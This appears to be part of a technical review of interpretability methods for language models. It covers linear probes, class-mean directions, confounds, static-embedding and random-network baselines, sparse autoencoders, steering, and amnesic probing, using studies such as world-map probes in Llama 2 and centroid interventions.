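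The benchmark's questions come from 21 templated files, and Kazei did not keep similar questions on the same side of the split. He argues that this helps the text baselines at least as much as the probe, which is plausible but untested. When a stricter grader with web search relabelled Qwen's answers, the probe's margin over the word baseline for refusal fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points. The baselines are simple, so a better text classifier might close more of the gap.

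*Structured but Silent* (2026) used stronger baselines to test whether probes can identify the capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a classifier based on word counts by 11.7 to 22.9 points on three properties. They also beat sentence embeddings from E5, a separate language model. These requests are a harder test than ordinary ones because a classifier that relies on the usual cues will get many of them wrong.

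### Llama's correctness signal and transfer

On two other collections of factual questions, the correctness probe beat the strongest baseline by much more for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-1.7B. The margins were 24.9 and 4.4 points on PopQA, and 21.3 and 9.6 points on TriviaQA. Size does not seem to be the main reason, because Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and its margin on PopQA was only 5.8 points. Kazei suspects that the cause is Llama's additional training to refuse questions it would get wrong, but the models differ in many other ways.

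Kazei then trained correctness probes on one collection and tested them on another without adjusting them. In Llama, the average margin over always guessing the most common label fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 points. In Qwen it fell from 8.7 to −1.2, and in Gemma from 13.1 to −7.0.

Llama's probes transfer across question sets, but they may largely be detecting refusals, which this test counts as incorrect answers. On ConfabQA, Llama answered about 240 questions correctly and refused at least 475, so a probe that only distinguished refusals from attempted answers would be right at least 91% of the time. The probes from PopQA and TriviaQA scored about 94%. Kazei repeated the tests within PopQA and TriviaQA without refusals, and Llama's margins were still 20.8 and 17.7 points, but he did not do this for the transfer test.

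Failures to transfer are also ambiguous. Gemma's probe from ConfabQA was right on only 38% of PopQA questions, where always choosing the most common label would score 80%. The probe uses both the direction and the cut-off it learned from ConfabQA. If Gemma's states for PopQA are shifted along that direction, most questions could fall on the wrong side of the cut-off even if the direction still ranks them well. Reporting AUROC as well as accuracy would distinguish a useless direction from a misplaced cut-off.

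### What the class-mean direction absorbed

ConfabQA also shows how confounds can affect a class-mean direction and a probe differently. In Qwen's last layer, the class-mean direction from confabulation to refusal was 63° from the direction of the probe's weights (cosine 0.46). Kazei checked which tokens had output vectors that matched each direction. The probe's direction matched mainly variants of "as", the usual first word of a refusal. The class-mean direction also matched "as", along with words such as "current", "currently" and "present". The class-mean direction therefore seems to include how recent the topic is as well as the refusal.

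The earlier comparison of the two directions predicts this. The class-mean direction had 96% of its length in the two directions in which the states varied most. The figure was 47% for the direction found by the probe, which gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within the groups. A researcher who called the class-mean direction "the refusal axis" would be counting much of the refused questions' topic as refusal.

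### A nationality probe that could read the prompt

A text-only baseline is useful only if it is given the same text as the model. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles in the role of a British or a Chinese academic. They averaged the hidden states over the words of each introduction and trained a logistic probe to predict nationality. They call each average a "centroid", although it summarises one text rather than a group. At layer 18, the probe scored 96.8% in cross-validation, compared with 37.1% for a classifier based on the words of the introductions. They conclude that the model represents cultural differences that its writing does not show.

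The prompts, however, stated the nationality. Each combined one of 45 templates with one of six descriptions of the author, three British and three Chinese. The researchers excluded the prompt's hidden states, but attention can carry information from the prompt to every word the model writes. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting information about nationality carried over from the prompt. The text classifier saw only the introductions, and could have scored 100% if it had also seen the prompts.

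The text baseline scored 37.1%, below the 50% expected by chance, so it cannot show that the text contains no cultural differences. The score is probably this low because introductions from the same template ended up on both sides of the split. Each template produced six introductions, three per nationality. If one of the British ones is held out, only two of the other five are British, so a classifier that assigned it the label of a random introduction from the same template would be right 40% of the time. The paper does not describe grouping the folds by template, which would probably raise the baseline to 50% or more.

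Jackson and colleagues also trained probes on one family of templates and tested them on another. Accuracy ranged from 58.9% to 93.3%, and five of the six results were above 84%. These results rule out a probe that only memorised templates, but since every family used the same six author descriptions, the probe could still have detected the nationality from the prompt. A better test would run the model on the finished introductions without the prompts and check whether the probe could still tell them apart.

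### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two texts that differ only in what the researcher wants to study. *Before the Choice* (2026) used this design to test whether a model represents the consequences of an option it did not choose. In one version of a task, the first of two next steps leads to a reward and the second to a dead end. In the other version, the outcomes are swapped, while the available labels and the model's choice stay the same. A probe that always predicts the same step gets exactly one of the two versions right, so it cannot beat chance.

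One way to control for word identity is to use the same word in different senses. "Paper" is concrete in "She folded the paper" and more abstract in "She rebutted the paper". The last token is the same in both, so its identity cannot explain a difference between the hidden states. But the verbs differ, and if all the concrete examples involve handling objects, the probe may detect handling rather than concreteness. The researcher therefore needs to use many kinds of context and hold some out for testing.

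Minimal pairs can also make information look more accessible than it is. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) varied one digit in school mathematics problems. Probes that compared all ten versions of a problem identified the digit with 0.96 accuracy in Ouro, a model that runs its layers repeatedly. Ordinary probes that saw one version of each problem reached only 0.31 in Ouro-2.6B, against a chance level of 0.10, even after training on 45,249 problems. The comparison between versions shows that the digit affects the state, but a claim about an internal axis requires evidence that one fixed direction identifies the digit in a new problem, which the comparison does not provide.

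### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every label appears equally often with every template. In the simplified sum at the start of this section, the average template vector is then the same for both classes, so it cancels out of the class-mean direction. If 80% of the abstract words but only 20% of the concrete words appear in template 1, then 60% of the difference between the two templates remains in that direction.

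*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) applied this design to probes for whether a model can tell a test from real use. Researchers often compare benchmark questions with casual requests, so a probe can score nearly 100% from the format alone. The study used all four combinations of format (benchmark or casual) and purpose (evaluation or deployment). When the training data include all four, the format no longer predicts the label. The study also matched the lengths of the casual deployment texts to those of the benchmark questions, and checked the rewritten texts for giveaways such as an "Answer:" field.

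Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much wording matters when everything else is fixed. He wrote six framings that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and put identical tasks inside each. This gave 36 class-mean directions for each of ten models. The average cosine between two directions was 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of framings but different tasks, and 0.37 when they came from different pairs, although all the directions were supposed to represent the same concept.

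Even 0.37 overstates the agreement, because some of the pairs share a framing. Noël found that 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. Each pair shares a framing with ten of the other 35. These figures imply an average cosine of about 0.27 between pairs that share neither framing. A researcher who used one pair of framings and many tasks would find an extremely stable direction, but it would mostly reflect the wording.

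The wording also affected whether larger models appeared to score higher or lower. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the pair of framings. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each pair gave a similar trend in both halves of the test items, so noise in the items does not explain the range. For comparisons between models, Noël recommends about nine or ten framings. Adding more test items would hardly help.

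The test set for these scores was also confounded. A word-count classifier separated its 400 items by label with an AUROC of 0.993, because the "testing" items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests. Crossing the framings used to define a direction does not correct for a test set in which format and label coincide.

### New wordings and topics

Crossing removes only the confounds that the researcher thought of. Testing on a new kind of text can expose others, provided they do not carry over to it. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested probes this way for properties such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. They wrote eight types of scenario with varied phrasing, names and genders, trained each probe on seven types and tested it on the eighth. If a probe had learned to associate intention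 with the vocabulary of one type of scenario, that association would not help it on another. For stories adapted from real social media posts, they split the items at random, which is a weaker test.

To test an abstract–concrete axis, a researcher could compute the centroids from political and geological words in two templates, then test them on words about music, law or cooking in new templates. The new abstract and concrete words should have similar lengths and frequencies. Otherwise, the centroids could transfer because the new words differ in length or frequency in the same way as the original ones.

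Braun proposes that, in tests for leaked benchmark questions, such matching should be strict enough that someone who sees only the texts cannot tell which group they came from. Few existing datasets meet this standard. Many put older texts in one group and newer ones in the other, and a classifier can often separate these by topic and style without using the model. One of the better examples is GSM1k, a set of mathematics problems written to match an older set in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers.

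Requiring that readers be unable to tell the label from the text is too strict for labels such as abstract versus concrete, because readers can always tell which words are abstract. Researchers can still rule out cues other than meaning by checking that a classifier given only length, frequency, token count and template predicts the label no better than chance.

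## Comparison with word statistics and untrained networks

A classifier that counts words is a weak baseline because it treats all words as unrelated. If all the animal sentences in its training data are about otters and herons, the word "badger" in a test sentence gives it no information. A probe on hidden states may still classify that sentence correctly, but this could be due to the model's word embeddings rather than its processing of the sentence, since the vector for "badger" is already close to those for "otter" and "heron" before the first layer. Researchers can check for this with static word embeddings and with networks that have the model's architecture but random weights.

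### Why words in similar company get similar vectors

Static embeddings are a summary of co-occurrence, meaning how often two words appear near each other. A common measure compares this with chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their frequencies. If "otter" and "river" appear together 20 times as often as expected by chance, the score is log 20, or about 3. Each word has a row of these scores, one for every word in the vocabulary. Methods such as Word2Vec in effect compress each row to a few hundred numbers, so words with similar rows get similar vectors. "Otter" and "badger" may rarely appear in the same sentence, but they get similar vectors because they appear near many of the same words.

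Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that co-occurrence alone can produce geometry that looks like knowledge of the world. Language models place the months of the year on a circle. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. If it depended on nothing else, the directions in which the month vectors vary most would follow sine and cosine waves, and month number m would lie, up to scale, at:

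(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

These points form a circle in calendar order. By similar reasoning, historical years should form an open curve, and the points for US states should vary smoothly with location on the map. The predictions matched both word embeddings and the hidden states of language models.

Karkada and colleagues left out "May", which is also a verb, and erased all the scores between pairs of the other months from a matrix based on Wikipedia. The resulting embeddings still put the months in order on a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" supply the missing information, because each appears more often with some months than with others. The months did not form a circle when the only other words were numbers, which have no season.

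Language models can still use context, which static embeddings cannot. When a prompt showed that "May" meant the month, the circle in a model's hidden states became clearer from layer to layer.

### The world map in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) made the best-known claim that a language model's hidden states contain a map. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama 2 models, along with places in the United States and New York City, artworks and news headlines. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each and trained a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. In the 70B model, R² on held-out names was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for historical figures' year of death, but only 0.36 for New York City, where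 many of the places are obscure. A plot of the predicted coordinates looked like a world map. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that the models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

They found that neural-network probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which supports the view that the representation is linear. They also recognised that the model might have just one direction per country. A probe could then learn each country's coordinates from its training labels, and the map would come from the probe instead of the model.

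To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. The error was about 0.07 when the country was in the training data and 0.16 to 0.17 when it was not. The probes tended to put a held-out country in the right direction from the middle of the map but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence and acknowledge that a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result.

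Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on the same names. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had already compared static embeddings with older language models on 3,527 cities. A linear probe on Word2Vec reduced the average error by 50% compared with shuffled coordinates. For two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa and one of GPT-2, the reduction was between 36% and 56%. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that those models were too small, and the later results support this explanation, since Llama 2 does much better than static embeddings.

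### Static vectors for the same names

Barenholtz ran the missing comparison by testing averaged static vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. The vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. For the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 0.88 for coordinates and 0.79 for year of death.

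Some of the words behind this result have little to do with geography. Names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while names of places further west were closer to the American universities "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "dengue". A linear probe can combine many such associations into a rough position.

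With averaged vectors, a name such as "Victoria" gets the same vector whether it refers to the Australian state or the Canadian city. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate entity vector for each Wikipedia article. Each entity vector is trained on the words around links to the article and on the other articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on held-out names that have an entity vector. For places, it gives R² for latitude and then longitude.

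| Vectors | Places, R² | Places, median error | Year of death, R² | Year of death, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, averaged | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec entities | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
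| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia on places and Llama on year of death by R², but compare less well by median error. Pythia's median error for places is only half that of the entity vectors. A minority of very large errors probably keeps its R² from being higher than theirs. Median error seems at least as relevant as R² to whether a model has a map.

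The entity vectors also have an advantage over the language models, because Barenholtz matched each name to the right article before looking up its vector. A language model has to work out from the name alone which place or person it refers to. The place names also come from Wikipedia, where an article about a town usually links to the article about its country. Barenholtz therefore presents the entity vectors as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the score once someone has identified the place or person.

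*World Properties without World Models* was needed because studies of this kind often omit the comparison, and some still do. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) built a time axis, a class-mean direction, from the difference between early and late texts. They used it to order State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 and news from 2020 to 2025. For the news, they compared the axis with one built from randomly chosen texts, which controls for chance but not for changes in vocabulary. Speeches from different decades mention different presidents, wars and technologies, so averaged static vectors might also put them in order.

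### Sorting into groups and ordering within them

A high R² for coordinates can come almost entirely from knowing the country. In Barenholtz's test data, 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude lie between countries. A rule that puts every place at the average location of its country therefore scores 0.96 and 0.97, higher than Llama's scores. Similarly, almost all the variance in year of death lies between centuries.

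Barenholtz measured the ordering within countries by subtracting each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlating what was left. The correlations for Llama, Pythia and GloVe were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.06 for latitude, and 0.23, 0.12 and 0.05 for longitude. Within centuries, no method exceeded 0.12 on the same test data. Barenholtz concludes that the models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations could also provide.

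However, another of Barenholtz's tests suggests that the hidden states contain more fine detail than these correlations imply. Barenholtz removed everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what remained. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama, and to 0.47 and 0.49 for Pythia. Nearly all the possible error lies between countries, so training fitted the original probe mainly to those differences, which apparently made it less accurate within countries.

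Removing the remaining structure shared with static vectors lowered Llama's correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, so much of the detail has no linear counterpart in those vectors. This is the study's best evidence that the models have something closer to a map. But a model that only sorted places into states or provinces would also produce a positive correlation within countries. Running the same test on the static vectors would show how large the models' advantage is.

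No method generalised to a continent that was missing from the probe's training data. Llama's R² fell from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than always guessing the average. GloVe's fell to −0.52 and −0.89. When the Americas were missing, the typical error in longitude was over 140 degrees for every method.

This test is harsh because a probe trained without the Americas has to predict longitudes further west than almost anything in its training data. A model could also represent positions on a globe accurately and still fail, because longitude is not a linear function of position on a sphere. The result is good evidence against a single direction that gives longitude everywhere, but weaker evidence against spatial knowledge in general. Holding out whole historical periods gave the language models a small advantage, with an R² of 0.19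 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors.

### Pain and emotion

The pain study shows most clearly why beating keyword counts is not enough. Independent reviewers used keywords and similar surface features to separate the study's pain sentences from the controls, and reached an AUROC of at most 0.73 on the sentences in natural language. They concluded that the separation was not lexical. Barenholtz then averaged static vectors for the same sentences and got 0.85 to 0.88. The language models scored 0.91 to 1.00, although those figures come from the best layer of each model.

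As in the language models, the cosine between pain and fear in the static vectors depended on the reference group. Relative to neutral sentences, it was +0.54 to +0.61 in the static vectors, compared with an average of +0.58 in the language models. Relative to the pooled controls, it was +0.03 to +0.13, compared with an average of +0.08. Both the large overlap with fear and the small distinct remainder can therefore arise without a model that processes sentences.

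The pain directions from every language model separated pain from intense positive experiences, a harder comparison on which the static vectors reached an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71. The language models' pain directions also overlapped more with sadness, with a cosine of +0.38 compared with +0.10 to +0.19 for the static vectors.

The fourth claim concerns emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories the model had written. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, so that the directions would reflect the concept and not the word. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent replication, in which Qwen2.5-7B followed the same prompt.

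Averaged static vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common emotion. Directions made from the vectors of the emotion words alone scored 28% to 33%. Banning the word "desperate" does not remove the vocabulary of desperate situations, such as arrest and unemployment. Similarly, for Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, excluding every comment with an emotion word or synonym lowered the average AUROC by only about 0.01.

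This comparison is weaker evidence than the other three, because there are no scores for Claude on the same stories. The original study also included scenarios in which one quantity changed while the wording stayed nearly the same. These scenarios are better evidence that the model does more than track vocabulary, because averaged word vectors are poorly suited to them.

### Effects that no embedding can test

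A static embedding has no output to change, so it cannot account for the results of an intervention. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama 2 whose weights resembled the probes' directions. They fixed one of these, a time neuron in the 7B model, at various values while the model completed prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19". This changed the most likely decade for all three works they tried: a song, a film and a book.

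They also set individual neurons to zero and identified the predictions that worsened most. For one space neuron, these included "Europe" at the end of a phrase about Mount Etna. For the two time neurons, most of the affected predictions were album and song titles rather than dates, which is harder to interpret. These experiments are small, but they provide direct evidence about whether the model uses the information.

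### What a random network preserves

A static embedding ignores context, and it also differs from a language model in its training data, training method and number of dimensions. A randomised-network baseline avoids most of these differences by running the same analysis on the same architecture with some or all of the trained weights replaced by random ones.

Random networks often do surprisingly well because each word has its own starting vector. A probe can still identify the word several layers later unless what the layers add is much larger than this vector. Attention with random weights also mixes in vectors from other positions, so each state contains some information about its context.

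What a comparison can show depends on what the researcher randomises:

| Randomised | Kept | What a better score for the trained model means |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | Architecture and input text | Training helped, perhaps only by improving the word vectors |
| All layers, but not the word vectors | Also the trained word vectors | The trained layers helped |
| The input vector at every occurrence of a token | Trained layers, but no consistent word identity | The result depends on consistent word vectors |
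| Labels | The trained model's hidden states | The states are related to the labels |

The "crane" test from the beginning illustrates the difference between the first two rows. Suppose the probe learns to tell the bird from the machine using sentences that mention feathers or concrete. A completely random network may pass this test on new sentences with the same two words, because attention mixes their vectors into the state for "crane". If the new sentences mention beaks and steel instead, it should fail, because its vectors for "beak" and "feather" are unrelated. A network with trained word vectors and random layers might still succeed, because its vectors for these words are similar. The trained model has to do better than this second network to show that its layers interpret "crane" in context.

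*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests two controls with narrower uses. Partially trained models can show when in training a structure appears. Random rotations of the hidden states are useful for testing claims about single neurons, because they change every individual coordinate but preserve distances and angles. For the same reason, they cannot change the result of a nearest-centroid analysis that uses Euclidean distance or cosine similarity.

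### Testing BERT and Pythia against random versions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the randomised-network test in three experiments, each with 100 random versions of the model. The p-value formula is the same as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT-Base, the researchers averaged the hidden states over each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict whether the sentence was positive or negative. The probes for every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on the fully randomised networks. However, the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might show a significant difference.

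This result makes sense if the random network acts as a compressed word count. The probe can then learn from the training sentences that "great" is positive and "awful" is negative.

If a trained model and a random network score the same, the experiment has not shown that training makes the label easier to decode. The trained model may still contain the information, because both networks may make it available equally well. The result also applies only to the analysis performed, here a linear probe on averaged states, and a different analysis might reveal an effect of training.

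In the second experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work, and was significantly higher than in the random networks only in those layers. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can do well on the other layers just by recognising the word. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, and recommends reporting how much the trained model improves on the random one.

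The third experiment used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places again, with Pythia-160M, a very small model. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors, randomised only the layers, and averaged the states over all the tokens in each name. The word vectors alone predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks.

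That number overstates the layers' contribution. The random networks' scores were very close to one another, so even a small improvement is many standard deviations. Random layers also lose some of the information in the word vectors, so a model whose layers did nothing would keep its initial R² of 0.45 and beat the random networks by 0.07. To show that the layers add information about location, their score has to exceed those of both the input vectors and the random networks.

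Larger models pass this stricter test easily. In Barenholtz's data, averaged input vectors from Pythia-2.8B predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.52 and 0.60, and the best layer raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.79. For Llama 2 7B, they rose from 0.53 and 0.60 to 0.88 for both. Those hidden states came from the last token instead of an average, so the comparison with Pythia-160M is not exact, but it suggests that a map decoded from a very small model may come mostly from its word vectors, while in larger models the layers add a great deal.

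### Readable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing results on untrained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. To score each feature, they had a language model write an explanation of what activates it, then use that explanation to judge which highlighted tokens had actually activated the feature.

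Trained and random models often had similar scores, especially the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. Readable features therefore seem to require little more than a consistent vector for each token. This matters for studies that describe an axis by listing the features on each side, such as the posts on abstract and concrete words.

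Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained models, later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that these features were more abstract. Heap and colleagues argue that the usual scores do not reflect this difference, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

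Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. On hidden states from trained models such as Gemma 2 2B, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge.

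One of the baselines used by Korznikov and colleagues is only partly random. It lets each feature's direction move during training as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at or above 0.8. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, almost any starting direction is nearly perpendicular to a given target, but a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to the target. Such an autoencoder can therefore learn a lot about the hidden states. Their stronger evidence comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

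## Testing whether the model uses the geometry

Comparisons with static embeddings and random networks help show whether a structure comes from training, but not whether the model's output depends on it. To test that, researchers change hidden states while the model runs, either by moving a state from one group towards another or by removing the direction that separates the groups. Both methods can give misleading results without the right controls.

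### Moving a state and removing a direction

To move the state h of an animal sentence towards the tools, the researcher replaces it with:

h′ = h + s (c_tool − c_animal)

Here s sets the size of the move, and s = 1 moves the state by the full distance between the centroids. The model then continues from the changed state, which tests whether adding the difference is enough to change the output.

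To test whether the model needs the difference, the researcher removes it. If v is the class-mean direction scaled to length 1, and m is the average of all states, the new state is:

h′ = h − [v·(h − m)] v

Every state now has the same position along v. Since any large change can disrupt a model, moves need several controls:

- **Random moves of the same length** show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. Later layers may ignore most random directions, so a harder control is the difference between the averages of two random sets of sentences, scaled to the same length.
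- **Moves towards a third group** test whether the effect is specific. Moving an otter sentence towards plants should make the model write about plants, not tools.
- **Several sizes** show whether the effect grows steadily or appears only when the change is very large.
- **Unrelated behaviour** should survive. After the move, the model should still write grammatical sentences in the same tense.

Removing a direction needs similar controls, such as removing random directions instead.

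### The design of The Shape of Wisdom

Rana's *The Shape of Wisdom* is one of the strongest cases for centroid evidence. It uses 2,256 facts from the public database Wikidata. The 62 possible answers are 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. The facts cover eight relations, such as a person's citizenship, the country a town is in and the country a film is from. Rana asked four models about each fact in up to three wordings and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt after every layer.

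An answer's centroid is the average hidden state for all questions to which the model gave that answer, correctly or not. Rana built the centroids from questions about half of the people, places and films, and tested them on the other half. A question counts as readable if its state is closest to the centroid of the answer the model gave. Each state is compared only with the centroids of answers of the same kind, so chance is about 4% for countries.

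In every model, readability jumps at a single layer. The lower rows of the table give readability at 90% of each model's depth, with the standard centroids and in three stricter tests.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the jump | 15 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
| Readability one layer before | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the jump | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
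| Standard centroids | 94% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Centroids from other relations | 91% | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| Centroids from other wordings | 94% | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Answer words removed | 94% | 90% | 91% | 85% |

The scatter ratio, which Rana calculated without whitening, also rises sharply at the jump. A text-only baseline, built from short sequences of letters in the question, reached 11% to 18%, compared with 6% to 8% for shuffled answers. This baseline uses only spelling, so averaged static vectors for the names would be a stricter test. Static vectors might explain much of the readability before the jump, but they could not explain a jump between two neighbouring layers.

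The transfer tests rule out several confounds. A country's centroid built from questions about people also identifies that country in questions about towns and films, so it does not just represent the type of question. Rana also compared models that gave different answers to the same question. In 66% to 88% of these cases, each model's state was closer to the centroid of its own answer than to the centroid of the other model's answer. The question's wording cannot explain this, because both models read the same question.

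The centroids also contain information about answers the model does not give. Some wrong answers were near misses, meaning the model picked the right answer when given four options. For these, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the state at the layer of the jump. For other wrong answers, it typically ranked between fourth and eighth. This ranking separated the two kinds of error with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, about as well as the model's final output probabilities did.

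### Moves before and after the jump

To test whether the models use the centroids, Rana took 121 to 233 wrongly answered questions per model and shifted each hidden state by the vector from the centroid of the answer given to the centroid of the right answer. Shifting the states at 90% of the model's depth corrected 97% of the errors in Llama 3.1 8B, 94% in Qwen, 97% in Gemma and 83% in Llama 3.2 1B. Random shifts of the same length changed the answer in 14% to 34% of cases, but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%.

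The effect of moving a state was also specific to the target answer. Moving a state towards a randomly chosen third answer made the model give that answer in 82% to 95% of cases. When the model had been right, moving its state to a wrong answer's centroid made it give that wrong answer in 68% to 89% of cases.

Before the jump, the same kind of move corrected at most 1% of errors, even though the model's answer could already be identified from the states there far more often than chance. Early moves are smaller because the centroids are closer together, which does not explain the failure. Full moves just before the jump, at 5% to 8% of the state's length, corrected 0% to 1% of errors, while half moves of about the same relative size after the jump corrected 4% to 16%.

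In Llama 3.2 1B, Rana also tried larger moves in the layers before the jump. At the layer of the jump, a move of 17% of the state's length corrected 36% of errors. In the earlier layers, a move of that size corrected at most 2%, and a move of 44% corrected at most 4%, no more than a random move did. These large early moves changed up to 28% of replies, but almost never to the right answer.

In the early layers, then, the label is partly decodable, but changing it has almost no useful effect. Rana suggests, but has not tested, that the answer reaches the last token only at the jump and overwrites anything added before. Another possibility is that the early change survives, but in a direction that later layers do not use for that answer. Adding a later layer's class-mean direction at an earlier layer would help distinguish these explanations. The model may also use its early information about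 the answer at another token, such as the end of the person's name.

Rana acknowledges that late-layer moves may simply write the answer into the output. These moves are large, at 42% to 49% of the state's length, and few layers remain to process them. Rana considers the contrast between early and late layers, together with the failure of random moves, stronger evidence than the 97% figure. The contrast is good evidence that the state's position matters after the jump, but it does not show what the centroids represent.

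A centroid might represent Argentina as the answer, or only a plan to say "Argentina". Removing the directions of the answer words from the states hardly changed how well the answer could be read from them, but a plan formed in the middle of the network need not lie along those directions. Rana also did not repeat the moves with those directions removed. Another useful test would be to ask the model for the capital of the person's country. If moving the state towards Argentina's centroid made the model say "Buenos Aires", the centroid would be less likely to represent only a plan to say "Argentina".

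The study does not report whether the moves left unrelated behaviour intact. It also covers only short questions with a fixed set of answers, in models with up to 9 billion parameters. Sports were the only answers that were not names, and their readability rose by 7 to 19 percentage points at the jump, compared with 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known removal method in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained linear classifiers to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last-layer states, removed the directions those classifiers used, and repeated this until no linear classifier could predict the property better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict the word at each position. In their main test, BERT could see the word itself, so its accuracy before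 any removal was 94%.

A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. The model may therefore use this information a little when words are hidden, but far less than the probe's accuracy might suggest.

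For a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell from 94% to 7%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy to 12%, so most of the drop could have come from general damage rather than from BERT's reliance on grammatical roles.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two more precise methods. The first removes a single class-mean direction per label. The second, *LEACE*, makes the smallest edit that leaves all the class means equal. The table shows word-prediction accuracy, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

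| Method | Grammatical role | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Repeated classifiers | 9% (5%) | 15% (5%) | 73% (90%) |
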